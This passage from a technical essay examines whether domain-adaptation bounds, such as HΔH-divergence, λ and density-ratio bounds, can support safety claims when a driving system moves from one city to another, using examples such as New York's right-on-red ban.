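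The 1,601 is the VC dimension of the linear classifier in the product-review experiments. Ben-David and colleagues left the sampling term out of their calculations there, reasoning that the unlabelled samples were large. But with the 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews they had per category, the term is about 9 by the formula, which is more than everything else in the bound combined. The omission did not harm their experiment, because it only compared the shapes of curves.

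The term is far larger for neural networks. Their VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable weights, and faster for deep networks. Ten million is a modest guess for the VC dimension of a small vision network, and a driving system may have hundreds of times as many weights. Even at ten million, the term alone makes the bound vacuous until there are 7.5 billion inputs from each area, when it falls to 1.

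The formula covers the worst case over all distributions, and the real sampling error may be much smaller. In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues left open whether bounds that depend on the data could be tighter. But even tighter bounds would leave a large data requirement. If a single event, fixed in advance, happens about half the time in each city, measuring the difference between its two frequencies to within 0.00001 takes about 20 billion scenes from each city. That calculation involves no hypothesis class or VC dimension, so the difficulty comes partly from requiring such precision about common events.

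### Cities that look different

A classifier will use any feature that distinguishes the cities, whether or not it matters for driving. *Urban Visual Intelligence* (2023), a survey of research on street-level images, reports that windows, balconies and street signs can distinguish Paris from other cities. It also describes accuracy at identifying a place as a measure of how distinctive the place is. *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists a method that identifies the right city for 85.9% of images from 56 cities, compared with about 2% for guessing. An operator with only two cities to separate, and many images from each, should expect a distance close to 2.

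Some of the measured difference between two areas may come from the images rather than the streets. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large image collections a picture came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, against 33% for guessing, and what it had learned was also of some use for recognising objects. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, repeated the test with three other networks, which scored 84% to 87%, and traced much of the success to image resolution. The collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint traces that depend on the original size.

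The most telling experiment used meaningless computer-generated textures. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in one of the collections, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to that collection. Networks trained only on the traces left by resizing, with the picture itself subtracted, reached 88% to 89% accuracy, better than networks trained on the pictures. Shrinking every image further and enlarging it again blurred the traces, and accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%.

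That is still about twice the rate of guessing, so resolution may not fully explain the result. Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that the collections hardly differ in content, because an algorithm that groups images by content, without using their source labels, matches the collections only 47% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm picks up the strongest pattern in the images, which may well be their subject (dogs, beaches, cars) rather than their collection. A simple linear classifier trained on the same image descriptions with the source labels reached 67%. If a vehicle operator's fleet in city B has newer cameras or different image compression, a classifier can separate the cities perfectly without using any difference in what is outside the car.

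Evidence can also be useful when the measured distance is large. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, adapted a simulated driver from Boston to Singapore by letting it practise in artificial traffic on Singapore's maps. They also trained a classifier to separate the artificial scenes from recorded Singapore traffic, using nine features such as speed and spacing. It scored 0.993. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random scene of one kind above a random scene of the other, so 0.5 means no separation. A score of 0.993 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.88. The artificial cars were typically 124 metres from their nearest neighbour, against 27 metres in the recordings, and almost all were moving, against about half. Yet practice in this traffic raised the driver's success rate on the recorded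 scenes from 42% to over 90%, an improvement that the classifier's score gave no reason to expect. Success meant reaching a goal in a nine-second scene, which is much weaker evidence than a safety record.

Wang and colleagues included a control that any operator could copy. They ran the same classifier on two sets of recorded Singapore scenes, in effect two random halves of the data, and it scored 0.501. Without such a control, it is hard to know how much of a measured distance comes from the method.

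An operator might try to stop differences in skyline from counting toward the distance by choosing an $H$ whose rules ignore skylines. The theorem allows this only if the deployed system belongs to $H$. A neural network that receives the whole image can respond to a skyline, so the operator would have to show separately that it never does, which is probably hard.

Knowing which event produces a large distance is often more useful than knowing the number. Kifer and colleagues considered the ability to describe a change, as well as detect it, a main advantage of their method. If the classifier tells the areas apart by their balconies, the operator can argue for setting the difference aside, but if it relies on tram tracks, the test drivers know to drive on streets that have them.

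### Differences that a summary hides

The obvious response to irrelevant detail is to describe each scene by a few attributes chosen for safety, such as weather, road type and traffic, and measure the distance between those descriptions. But summarising can only reduce total variation. Let $g$ assign each input to its category. Then

$$\max_C\big|P_S(g(x)\in C)-P_T(g(x)\in C)\big|\;\le\;\sup_E\big|P_S(E)-P_T(E)\big|$$

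because "$g(x)$ lies in $C$" is itself an event about inputs, so every difference on the left also appears on the right.

Suppose the weather is adverse 30% of the time in both cities, always as rain in A and always as fog in B. With two categories, clear and adverse, the distance is 0. Splitting "adverse" into rain and fog raises it to 0.3. Finer categories can raise the distance further but never lower it. The random projection in the 2006 experiment lowered the distance by discarding such distinctions.

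A large distance, measured with enough data, refutes the claim that the inputs in the two cities are distributed alike, though the difference may be harmless. A small distance cannot establish that claim, because a finer description of the inputs or a better classifier might reveal a difference that the measurement missed.

The most drastic summary discards frequencies. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center build an operational design domain (ODD) from recorded data. They define two ODDs as similar if they can produce the same set of outputs, apart from outputs that come only from negligible sets of inputs. In their example, one ODD contains pairs of non-negative numbers that add up to at most 2, and its output is the sum. The other contains single numbers from 0 to 2, and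 its output is the number itself. Both can produce any number from 0 to 2, so they are similar.

If all inputs in each ODD are equally likely, however, the first ODD produces sums near 2 much more often than sums near 0, while the second produces all values equally often. The total variation distance between the two output distributions is 0.25. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out the frequency and relative danger of outputs, and they leave refinements for later work. The current definition makes a claim about conditions precise, so it can help determine whether two specifications describe the same problem, but it cannot support a claim about failure rates.

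### Distances over ODD attributes

Adding attributes makes a summary less coarse, but the number of categories grows exponentially. Twenty attributes with three levels each make $3^{20}$ combinations, about 3.5 billion. At the rates given above, ignoring constant factors, testing for exact equality with a known distribution would take about 59,000 scenes, and estimating the distance would take well over 160 million.

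An operator who compares how often each combination occurs in two samples will get a large distance for any two samples. If all the combinations were equally common, two samples of a million scenes each from the same city would have only about 290 matching pairs of scenes, and the measured distance between the city and itself would be above 0.999. Real traffic concentrates on far fewer combinations, so the error would be smaller, but raw frequencies still tend to overstate the distance between areas. Trained classifiers understate it.

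The usual remedy is to assume that most attributes are unrelated. In their 2025 study of how well a set of test scenarios represents a TOD, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let weather and speed depend on road type, and traffic on the time of day, and assume no other connections. Eight numbers then fix the frequencies of all 32 categories, instead of 31. The researchers expect realistic ODDs, with many more variables, to rely on similar simplifications. Differences in the omitted connections then don't count toward the distance. In the example with stop signs and painted lines, each feature is equally common in both cities, so a model that treats them as unrelated gives a distance of 0, although the true distance is 0.5.

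The same study compares a suite of 1,600 synthetic scenarios with an estimated TOD, finds a total variation distance between 0.00114 and 0.00452, and concludes that the suite is highly representative. Such a small distance is surprising because the suite oversamples difficult conditions on purpose. Its designers multiplied the weight of adverse weather by 1.4, of urban roads by 1.3 and of night by 1.25, with smaller increases for heavy traffic and low speeds.

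The explanation appears to lie in where the TOD estimate comes from. The method starts with an analyst's guess at the frequencies, $y$, and gives it a strength $n_0$, as though the analyst had already seen $n_0$ scenarios. It then combines the guess with observed counts from the TOD. But the only counts that the worked example supplies are those of the suite itself. If $\pi$ is the suite's own distribution, the estimated TOD differs from the suite by

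$$\frac{n_0\,y+1600\,\pi}{n_0+1600}-\pi=\frac{n_0}{n_0+1600}\,(y-\pi)$$

The distance is then the gap between the guess and the suite, multiplied by a fraction that is tiny when $n_0$ is small compared with 1,600. The published values follow this pattern closely.

| Strength of the guess, $n_0$ | Published distance | $n_0/(n_0+1600)$ | Distance divided by fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00114 | 0.0031 | 0.37 |
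| 10 | 0.00227 | 0.0062 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.00452 | 0.0123 | 0.37 |

The constant ratio implies a gap of 0.37 between the suite and the analyst's guess about the real world, but the probabilities and weights printed in the paper give a gap of only about 0.11. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The gap is therefore roughly 10% to 40%, and the calculation reduces it to less than 0.5%.

No gap can exceed 1, so with $n_0$ at 20 or less, the distance for a suite of 1,600 scenarios cannot exceed 0.0124. Even a suite containing only foggy motorways at night would therefore pass as representative. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues write that the distance approaches its upper limit when a suite is badly mismatched. This would be true if the counts came from independent observations of the TOD, as their general method assumes. They present the example as a simplified illustration and list the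 dependence between suite and TOD data among the problems for future work.

Even if a suite matched the TOD perfectly, comparing it with 1,600 new, independent scenes from the real city would typically give a distance of about 0.05 by chance alone, more than ten times the largest published value. Reducing this chance component to 0.001 would take about four million scenes, even with only 32 categories. In the bound, a distance of 0.001 still allows 1,000 extra failures per million scenarios, while the system in city A fails about twice per million.

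## The best behaviour that both areas share

Even if an operator could measure the distance between two cities exactly and found it to be zero, the bound in Theorem 2 would still contain $\lambda$, the smallest combined error of any single rule in $H$. Assuming that $\lambda$ is small means assuming that at least one way of driving in $H$ is good in both cities, though the operator need not know which one.

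### Finding a ceiling for λ

Because $\lambda$ is a minimum, any rule $h'$ with a known error rate in both cities gives a ceiling on it:

$$\lambda\le\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')$$

Measuring the target error of $h'$ requires driving in city B, or recorded scenes from B with known correct responses. But anyone with such scenes can run the deployed system on them and measure its target error directly, without the theorem.

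Testing a rule other than the deployed system saves no data. If a rule completes $n$ scenarios without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. Showing that $h'$ fails less than once per million scenarios in B therefore takes about three million failure-free scenarios there. If the deployed system drove those scenarios without a failure instead, the same limit would apply to it.

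Human driving records from both cities can put a limit on $\lambda$, but that limit is too high to show that the system is at least as safe as a human driver in B, as the BUILD America 250 Act would require of automated trucks. If $H$ contains a rule that drives as well as humans do, $\lambda$ is at most the sum of the human failure rates in A and B. With that sum in place of $\lambda$, the bound on the system's failure rate in B is higher than the human rate there, even if the system has a perfect source record and the distance is zero.

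Source data alone give only a lower bound on $\lambda$, which cannot be less than the smallest source error in $H$. Methods for predicting a classifier's error in a new domain face the same difficulty. *ODD* (2025), whose title does not refer to operational design domains, equates a high $\lambda$ with low "adaptability", but its method has no labels for the target data.

### Interleaved inputs

Covariate shift does not guarantee a small $\lambda$. If every input calls for the same response in both cities, a rule that always gives that response makes no errors in either, but $H$ may not contain such a rule. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that shows how much this matters.

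The inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and $H$ contains the threshold rules, which answer 1 below some point and 0 from there upwards. The two cities share out evenly spaced points, a small distance $\xi$ apart. City A, the source, has the odd multiples of $\xi$, and the right response to all of them is 0. City B, the target, has the even multiples, and the right response is always 1. Within each city all points are equally likely. With $\xi=2/23$, each city has six points:

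| Position, in multiples of $\xi$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | B | A | B | A | … | B | A |
| Right response | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … | 1 | 0 |

Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both cities, so the right response to a point never changes between them. The HΔH-divergence is small because two threshold rules disagree on a single interval, and the numbers of A points and B points in any interval differ by at most one. Each city has a threshold rule that makes no errors there, but no threshold rule does well in both cities.

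Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give the distance as $\xi$, $\lambda$ as $1-\xi$, and the target error of the best source rule as at least $1-\xi$. These values are right only up to a constant factor, because each of the six points has a probability of 1/6, which is about $2\xi$. The exact values are 1/6 for half the divergence and 5/6 for $\lambda$, and a rule that makes no errors in A is wrong on at least five of the six points in B. With 100 points in each city, half the divergence is 0.01 and $\lambda$ is 0.99.

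No real city has inputs like these, but the example shares one feature with camera data. Almost no image from city B has an exact duplicate in city A, so there is almost never an identical pair whose right responses could differ. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when possible inputs far outnumber the sampled ones, almost any labels in the two samples are consistent with covariate shift. The useful claim for an operator would be that *similar* images call for the same response in both cities, which is stronger than covariate shift and could turn out to be false.

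### Why both terms are necessary

The bound applies to simple methods that learn in the source and are then used in the target without adaptation. A more sophisticated algorithm might use unlabelled scenes from city B to adapt. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that without target labels, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed if the only assumptions are covariate shift and a small distance, or covariate shift and a small $\lambda$.

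A small distance is not enough, as the interleaved points show when nobody knows the right responses in B. Those responses might all be 1 or all be 0. Covariate shift holds in both cases, and both produce the same labelled data from A and unlabelled data from B. Each answer the algorithm's rule gives in B is right in one case and wrong in the other, so the rule's two target errors add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The general theorem covers every class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. For any algorithm and any amount of data, some labelling makes the target error at least 1/2 with a probability of at least 1/2.

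For a small $\lambda$, the proof uses a condition that is rare in A and universal in B. Suppose the top 1% of the line contains 1% of A's scenes and all of B's, with the two cities' points again interleaved. In A, the right response is 0 in the 2% of the line just below that stretch and 1 everywhere else. In B, the right response is always 1 in one world and always 0 in the other. In either world, some threshold is right throughout B and wrong in at most 2% of A, so $\lambda$ is at most 0.02. The data are again the same in both worlds.

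An obvious remedy is to give extra weight to A's scenes from the top 1%, since they most resemble B, but nothing in the data shows whether to do so. With the extra weight, the algorithm gives 1 throughout B, which is entirely right in one world and entirely wrong in the other. Without it, the best threshold for A gives 0 throughout B, with the opposite results.

These theorems are about algorithms that learn a rule, but the argument also applies to an operator who has a finished system and wants a ceiling on its error. The system's target errors in the two worlds add up to 1, and any method of calculating a ceiling from the data gives the same answer in both worlds. A ceiling that is valid in both must therefore be at least 1/2. *A theory of learning from different domains* had already shown that a small distance and a small $\lambda$ are together enough for a useful ceiling, and assuming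 covariate shift as well adds nothing.

*When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) uses a similar technique for linear regression. Its proof constructs a set of possible targets with identical unlabelled data, so telling them apart requires labelled target examples.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues suggest that a good assumption for domain adaptation should have an exact mathematical form, lead to a guarantee, and be something an expert in the field can judge. They suspect that very few assumptions in use meet all three requirements. The assumption that $\lambda$ is small meets the first two. A traffic engineer could probably judge whether two cities have broadly compatible rules, but judging whether $\lambda$ is below one in 100,000 would be much harder.

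### How much data learning can take

Even when the data can in principle settle the matter, a learner may need far too much of it. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study a case with very favourable assumptions. Covariate shift holds, no input is more than twice as likely in the target as in the source, and the learner knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect rule for the target. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of slides, gives the exact result. With $s$ labelled source inputs and $t$ unlabelled target inputs, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if

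$$s+t<\sqrt{\big(1-2(\epsilon+\delta)\big)\,|X|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs.

If $\epsilon$ is 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, the minimum sample for the 3.5 billion combinations of 20 three-level attributes is about 49,000 scenes, which a fleet could collect. For black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels, the minimum is over 900 trillion. Ben-David and Urner also found nearly matching upper limits, and most of the sample can be unlabelled target data, which are cheaper.

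This obstacle matters less to an operator whose system already fails rarely in the source area. Under the same assumptions, a fixed system's failure rate in the target area is at most twice its rate in the source area. The operator would still have to show that no input is more than twice as likely in the target area as in the source area. According to Ben-David's slides, learning such ratios may also take unrealistically large samples.

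Another way to exclude interleaved points is to assume that nearby inputs usually call for the same response. Under this assumption and some others, the slides give an upper limit on the error of a simple method that treats each target input like the nearest source input. The part of this limit that depends on the number of source examples, $m$, shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/(k+1)}$, where $k$ is the number of features. With 20 features, reducing that part to a tenth requires $10^{21}$ times as much data. The assumption can also fail because traffic law may set different rules for two nearly identical street corners.

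### Turning right on red

New York City's ban on turning right on red is a rule of this kind. The state's traffic law, as *New York State Law* reproduces it, allows the turn "except in a city having a population of one million or more". Only New York City is that large in the state. NYC DOT's *Right Turn on Red* describes how the city's transport department examined every junction with traffic lights on Staten Island for places where it could safely allow the turn. Yonkers, a city of about 200,000 people, borders the Bronx, so a car can drive from a street where the turn is legal to a similar one where it is not.

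Let Yonkers be the source and New York City the target. In each city, a share $q$ of scenes shows the car stopped at a red light, about to turn right, with the way clear and no sign about turning. Suppose the correct response is to turn in Yonkers and to wait in New York City.

If the system cannot tell which city it is in, it gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them. Every rule's two errors therefore add up to at least $q$, and so $\lambda\ge q$. More generally, let $C$ be the set of inputs that occur in both cities and call for opposite responses. Then

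$$\lambda\;\ge\;\sum_{x\in C}\min\{D_S(x),\,D_T(x)\}$$

because any rule must be wrong about each such input in at least one of the cities.

If the system knows its location, it can turn in Yonkers and wait in New York. That rule is right in both cities, so $\lambda$ can be 0. But $H$ now contains both "turn in both cities" and "turn only in Yonkers". These rules agree in Yonkers but disagree on a share $q$ of New York scenes, so half the HΔH-divergence is at least $q$. The table shows the result when $q$ is 1% and every rule is right in all other scenes.

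| Does the system know the city? | Rule | Error in Yonkers | Error in New York | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ | Bound for New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Turn | 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| No | Wait | 1% | 0 | 0 | 1% | 2% |
| Yes | Turn in both cities | 0 | 1% | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| Yes | Turn only in Yonkers | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| Yes | Wait in both cities | 1% | 0 | 1% | 0 | 2% |
| Yes | Turn only in New York | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 | 2% |

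Giving the system its location moves the 1% from $\lambda$ to the distance and leaves the bound unchanged. "Turn in both cities" and "turn only in Yonkers" both have a perfect record in Yonkers and a bound of 1%, although only the first breaks the law in New York, and it does so at every such light. To tell them apart, the operator has to read the statute and check how the system behaves under it.

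The distance is likely to be larger for a real system. If a neural network receives the car's position, $H$ may contain two rules that agree on every scene in Yonkers and disagree on every scene in New York. The HΔH-divergence is then 2, its maximum, and the bound is vacuous. A network that receives only images might separate the cities just as well by their buildings and street furniture. Engineers could limit the problem by using location only to look up local rules in a short table. This would add little to the distance if the table governed few scenes, but they would then have to show that the rest of the system does not respond to which city the car is in.

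The example treats waiting in Yonkers as an error, although waiting is also legal there, because Theorem 2 assumes one right response to each input. If both responses counted as right in Yonkers and the system could not tell the cities apart, "wait" would make no errors in either city, so $\lambda$ would be 0. The distance and the source error of "turn" would also be 0, so the formula would cap the error of "turn" in New York at 0, although its true error there is $q$. The proof fails at the step that bounds the disagreement between two rules in the source by the sum of their errors, because here both rules are right but disagree.

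The operator must therefore pick one response and count the other as an error, even if it is harmless. If the operator picks "wait" as the right response in Yonkers too, $\lambda$ becomes 0, but "turn" then has a source error of $q$, so its bound is again $q$. Some differences leave no cautious option that works in both places. For example, a driver has to choose a side of the road, and traffic keeps to the right in Boston and to the left in Singapore.

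### Making two areas look alike

Describing scenes more coarsely can lower the measured distance between two cities, but it can also raise $\lambda$. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove this for any transformation of the inputs. Many methods of domain adaptation, including domain-adversarial networks, look for a transformation that makes the source and target hard to tell apart while keeping source error low. Let $\phi$ be the transformation and $H_\phi$ the rules that use only its output. Since $H_\phi$ is part of $H$,

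$$d_{H_\phi\Delta H_\phi}\le d_{H\Delta H}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda_{H_\phi}\ge\lambda_H$$

A smaller set of rules has fewer pairs that can disagree, but also fewer candidates for the best joint rule. In the right-on-red example, removing location from the input lowers the halved divergence from 1% to 0 and raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1%.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which making the source and target inputs look alike leaves no rule that works well in both. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The right response is 1 for source inputs above −1/2 and target inputs below 3/2, and 0 otherwise. A rule that answers 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 is right everywhere, so $\lambda$ is 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target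 input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so no test on the inputs can separate them. But the right response is now 1 in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. Every rule's source and target errors therefore add up to 1, so the better a rule does in the source, the worse it does in the target.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a general lower limit. Let $d_{JS}$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, from 0 to 1. Let $Y$ stand for the right responses and $Z$ for the transformed inputs. If the distance for $Y$ is at least as large as the distance for $Z$, then for any rule $h$ that uses only the transformed inputs,

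$$\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

For example, suppose braking is right in 10% of source scenes and 30% of target scenes, and the transformation makes the inputs in the two cities indistinguishable. The formula then gives a combined error of at least 2.3%, but simple counting gives a minimum of 20%, because any rule must brake equally often in both cities. If it brakes in 10% of scenes, it wrongly fails to brake in at least 20% of target scenes. If it brakes more often to reduce those failures, it adds at least as many wrong stops in the source.

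Both calculations detect only differences in how often each response is right. In the counterexample, each response is right half the time in both domains, so the formula gives a lower limit of 0 while the true combined error is 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and also offer an upper bound that replaces $\lambda$ with how often the right responses differ between the domains, but that too requires target labels.

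Zhao and colleagues trained a domain-adversarial network to read digits from one collection of images (the source) and tested it on another (the target). In all four pairings, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten rounds of training and then gradually fell. Source accuracy kept rising, so an operator who watched only that would have missed the fall. The digits occurred in different proportions in the collections, so the pattern fits the theory, though it doesn't prove that the difference in proportions caused the fall.

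Johansson and colleagues give an example in which the data cannot show which transformation is harmful. The earlier stop signs and painted lines can illustrate it, with a law that requires a stop at every sign. In city A, half the junctions have only a sign and the rest have only a line. In city B, half have both and half have neither. An engineer who describes junctions by the sign alone or the line alone will find no difference between the cities, since each is present at half the junctions in both. The rules "stop if there is a sign" and "stop if there is no line" are also both always right in A. In B, however, the sign rule is always right and the line rule is always wrong. Only $\lambda$ distinguishes the two descriptions (it is 0 with the sign and 1 with the line), and calculating it requires the right responses in B.

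### Averaging over possible cities

One reply to these results is that real operating areas are not chosen to be the worst case. An operator with any experience of cities would not think a red light equally likely to mean stop or go. Dong, Liu and Mao develop this reply in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025). They start from a prior, a probability distribution over combinations of a source, a target and a labelling rule that covers both. They then update the prior to a posterior using data from the source and unlabelled data from the target, and judge a learner by its average error instead of its worst.

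The best learner gives each target input the response that the posterior makes most probable. To measure how hard the task is, Dong and colleagues define the *posterior target label uncertainty*,

$$U=E_{x\sim D_T}\Big[-\sum_y\rho(y\mid x)\log_2\rho(y\mid x)\Big]$$

where $\rho(y\mid x)$ is the posterior probability that $y$ is the right response to $x$. For a yes-or-no decision, $U$ runs from 0, when the right responses are certain, to 1, when they are all even bets. If $e^*$ is the best learner's expected error given the data, every learner's expected error is at least $U^2/4+(e^*)^2$.

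One of their examples can describe braking. Suppose scenes have an urgency between −2 and 2, and braking is right above some threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1. City B has only scenes between −1 and 1. If city A has only scenes outside that range, its record gives no information about the threshold. The uncertainty is then 0.72, and even the best learner can expect to be wrong in 25% of B's scenes. If A also has scenes as close to the middle as −0.5 and 0.5, and the threshold lies between those two values, the uncertainty falls to 0.36 and the expected error to 12.5%. (The paper prints about 5%, but its average of 6% over all thresholds implies 12.5%.)

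Prior knowledge can also make a task easy when the distance is at its maximum. In another example by Dong and colleagues, the boundary between the two responses always runs through the middle of the target's inputs. A learner can therefore find the boundary from unlabelled target data, and the uncertainty is 0 even though the HΔH-divergence is at its maximum. Similarly, someone who has read New York's traffic law only needs to know which city the car is in to tell whether it may turn. For this example to fit the model, the city has to be part of the input, because Dong and colleagues assume one labelling rule for both domains.

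Without that knowledge, an average can be misleading. Suppose an operator knows only that 98% of American cities allow the turn and that such turns come up in 1% of scenes. The best policy is to turn, with an expected error of 0.02% in a new city. In New York, which bans it, the error would be 1%, fifty times higher. The 0.02% is correct as an average over cities, but a safety case has to cover the city where the vehicles will drive.

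It is also unclear where a prior over cities would come from. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify one precisely, but think it is sometimes possible, such as when related graphical models describe the source and target. Legal codes can settle written rules but not local habits. Experience in other cities helps, and statistical methods exist for learning from it, but the number of cities is small. Suppose Waymo had found no conflict of a certain kind in its 14 cities. Even if those cities were a random sample, up to 19% of all cities could have such a conflict, at 95% confidence. The sample isn't random, because companies choose where to launch.

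For rare failures, the result also depends heavily on the prior's smallest probabilities. Suppose an assessor is 99.9% sure that city B contains no unknown conflict with the system's behaviour, and thinks that any such conflict would cause a failure in 1% of scenarios. The remaining 0.1% adds 10 expected failures per million scenarios, about five times the total failure rate in city A. If the assessor were 99.99% sure, the remaining doubt would add only one. It is hard to see what evidence other than driving in B could justify choosing one level of confidence over the other.

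## Why rare failures need a bound on ratios

Adding a distance of a few percentage points to the source error does little harm when errors are common, as with a program that mislabels a quarter of the words in a new kind of text. But it is too much for a driving system that fails once in 100,000 scenarios, because almost any such distance between two real cities is thousands of times larger than the failure rate. Most published bounds nevertheless add the distance. Of the 24 bounds that Redko and colleagues tabulated in their survey, 18 add it to the source error and only three multiply the two.

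### Adding and multiplying

Suppose scenarios in two cities, a source and a target, fall into four conditions. The *density ratio* of a condition is how many times more likely it is in the target than in the source.

| Condition | Source share | Target share | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Dry night | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Wet day | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Wet night | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 |

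The total variation distance is 0.10, the combined rise in the probabilities of the two wet conditions. Suppose also that the system fails in 1 of every 100,000 source scenarios, and that its failure rate within each condition is the same in both cities. The additive bound for a fixed system then gives an upper bound on the target failure rate of 0.00001 + 0.10 = 0.10001, or about 10,000 failures per 100,000 scenarios.

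Multiplying the source failure rate by the largest ratio of target share to source share gives a far lower ceiling. The target failure rate is the sum, over the four conditions, of each condition's target share times its failure rate. No condition's target share is more than twice its source share, so the target failure rate is at most twice the source failure rate, or 2 in 100,000. A system that fails only on wet nights reaches that ceiling, while one that fails only on dry days fails less often in the target than in the source, at 0.83 in 100,000.

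The dry and wet cities from the first section show the same contrast. The additive bound for the wet city was about 250,000 failures per million scenarios. Wet scenarios are six times as common there as in the dry city, where the failure rate is 1.95 per million, so the ratio bound is 6 × 1.95 = 11.7 per million. The wet city's true rate is 6.70 per million.

In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) state the additive bound for a fixed rule and call it uninformative in general, because the distance can be large even when adaptation is easy. They replace that distance with one that equals half the HΔH-divergence for yes-or-no decisions, but the new distance is still an added term in their bounds.

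Ratios for common conditions also take little data to estimate. With 10,000 scenes from each city, an operator would know the ratio for wet nights to within about 10% (a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 2.2). For the additive bound, the operator would need to know the difference in shares to within 0.00001, which takes billions of scenes.

An operator who knew the failure rate in every condition could calculate the target rate directly, without the bound. But these rates are hard to estimate when failures are rare. A million source scenarios would contain about ten failures, spread over four conditions in this example and over thousands in a realistic ODD. The ratio bound uses only the total number of failures, so the operator doesn't need a rate for each condition.

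The bound on ratios still assumes that failure rates within each condition stay the same. If they could rise by up to a factor of $c$ in the new city, the ceiling becomes $2c$ in 100,000. This is a smaller increase than an additive bound would require, but $c$ cannot be estimated from weather and traffic records.

### A bound with a ratio and a remainder

The additive bound and the ratio bound are special cases of one inequality. Let $F$ be the set of failures, as in the bound for a fixed system, and choose any number $r\ge 1$. Then

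$$P_T(F)=r\,P_S(F)+\big[P_T(F)-r\,P_S(F)\big]\;\le\;r\,P_S(F)+\sup_E\big[P_T(E)-r\,P_S(E)\big]$$

The last term is the most by which the target probability of any event $E$ can exceed $r$ times its source probability. When $r=1$, this term is the total variation distance. When $r$ is the largest density ratio, the term is 0 and the bound is $r$ times the source probability.

Liu, Cuff and Verdú (2015), in *$E_{\gamma}$-Resolvability*, call this excess $E_\gamma$, writing $\gamma$ for $r$, and show that it never increases as $\gamma$ grows. They also note that it appears in the definition of differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's data can change the probability of any published result by no more than a fixed factor plus a small remainder.

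If failure rates within each condition stay the same, we can calculate the excess by subtracting $r$ times the source share from the target share for each condition and adding up the positive results. The table applies this to the two cities.

| $r$ | Excess | Ceiling on failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10,001 |
| 1.5 | 0.025 | 2,501.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.005 | 501.9 |
| 1.99 | 0.0005 | 52 |
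| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

Lowering $r$ from 2 to 1.99 reduces the ceiling by 0.01 failures per 100,000 but adds 50 to it. In general, the best choice is the smallest $r$ for which source scenarios with a density ratio above $r$ are no more common than failures. The resulting ceiling equals the failure rate in the worst case, where all the failures occur in the conditions whose shares have grown by the largest factor. The shares and the total source failure rate alone therefore cannot give a lower ceiling.

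Two cities with different distributions can still have an excess of 0. *$f$-divergence Inequalities* (2015) notes that this can happen whenever $r$ is above 1, and here it happens at $r=2$ although three of the four shares differ. This tolerance is useful in a safety argument, because the operator only needs to limit how much more common any condition becomes.

### Conditions that the source never contained

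Suppose that 1% of scenarios in the new city involve trams, which the source city does not have, and that the other shares shrink in proportion. The density ratio for trams is infinite, and the excess cannot fall below 0.01 however large $r$ is. The best available ceiling is about 0.01002, or 1,002 failures per 100,000 scenarios, compared with 2 before. A better proof would not lower it, because the source record contains no evidence about trams and the system might fail every time it meets one.

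The operator can lower the ceiling with separate evidence about trams. If the system fails in at most 1 in 1,000 tram scenarios, trams add at most 1 failure per 100,000 scenarios overall. Showing this rate takes 3,000 tram scenarios without a failure, by the rule of three (the $3/n$ limit in the previous section). The vehicle would have to drive 300,000 scenarios on ordinary roads in the new city to meet that many trams. A test track could supply the tram scenarios instead, provided that the staged ones are as varied and difficult as real ones.

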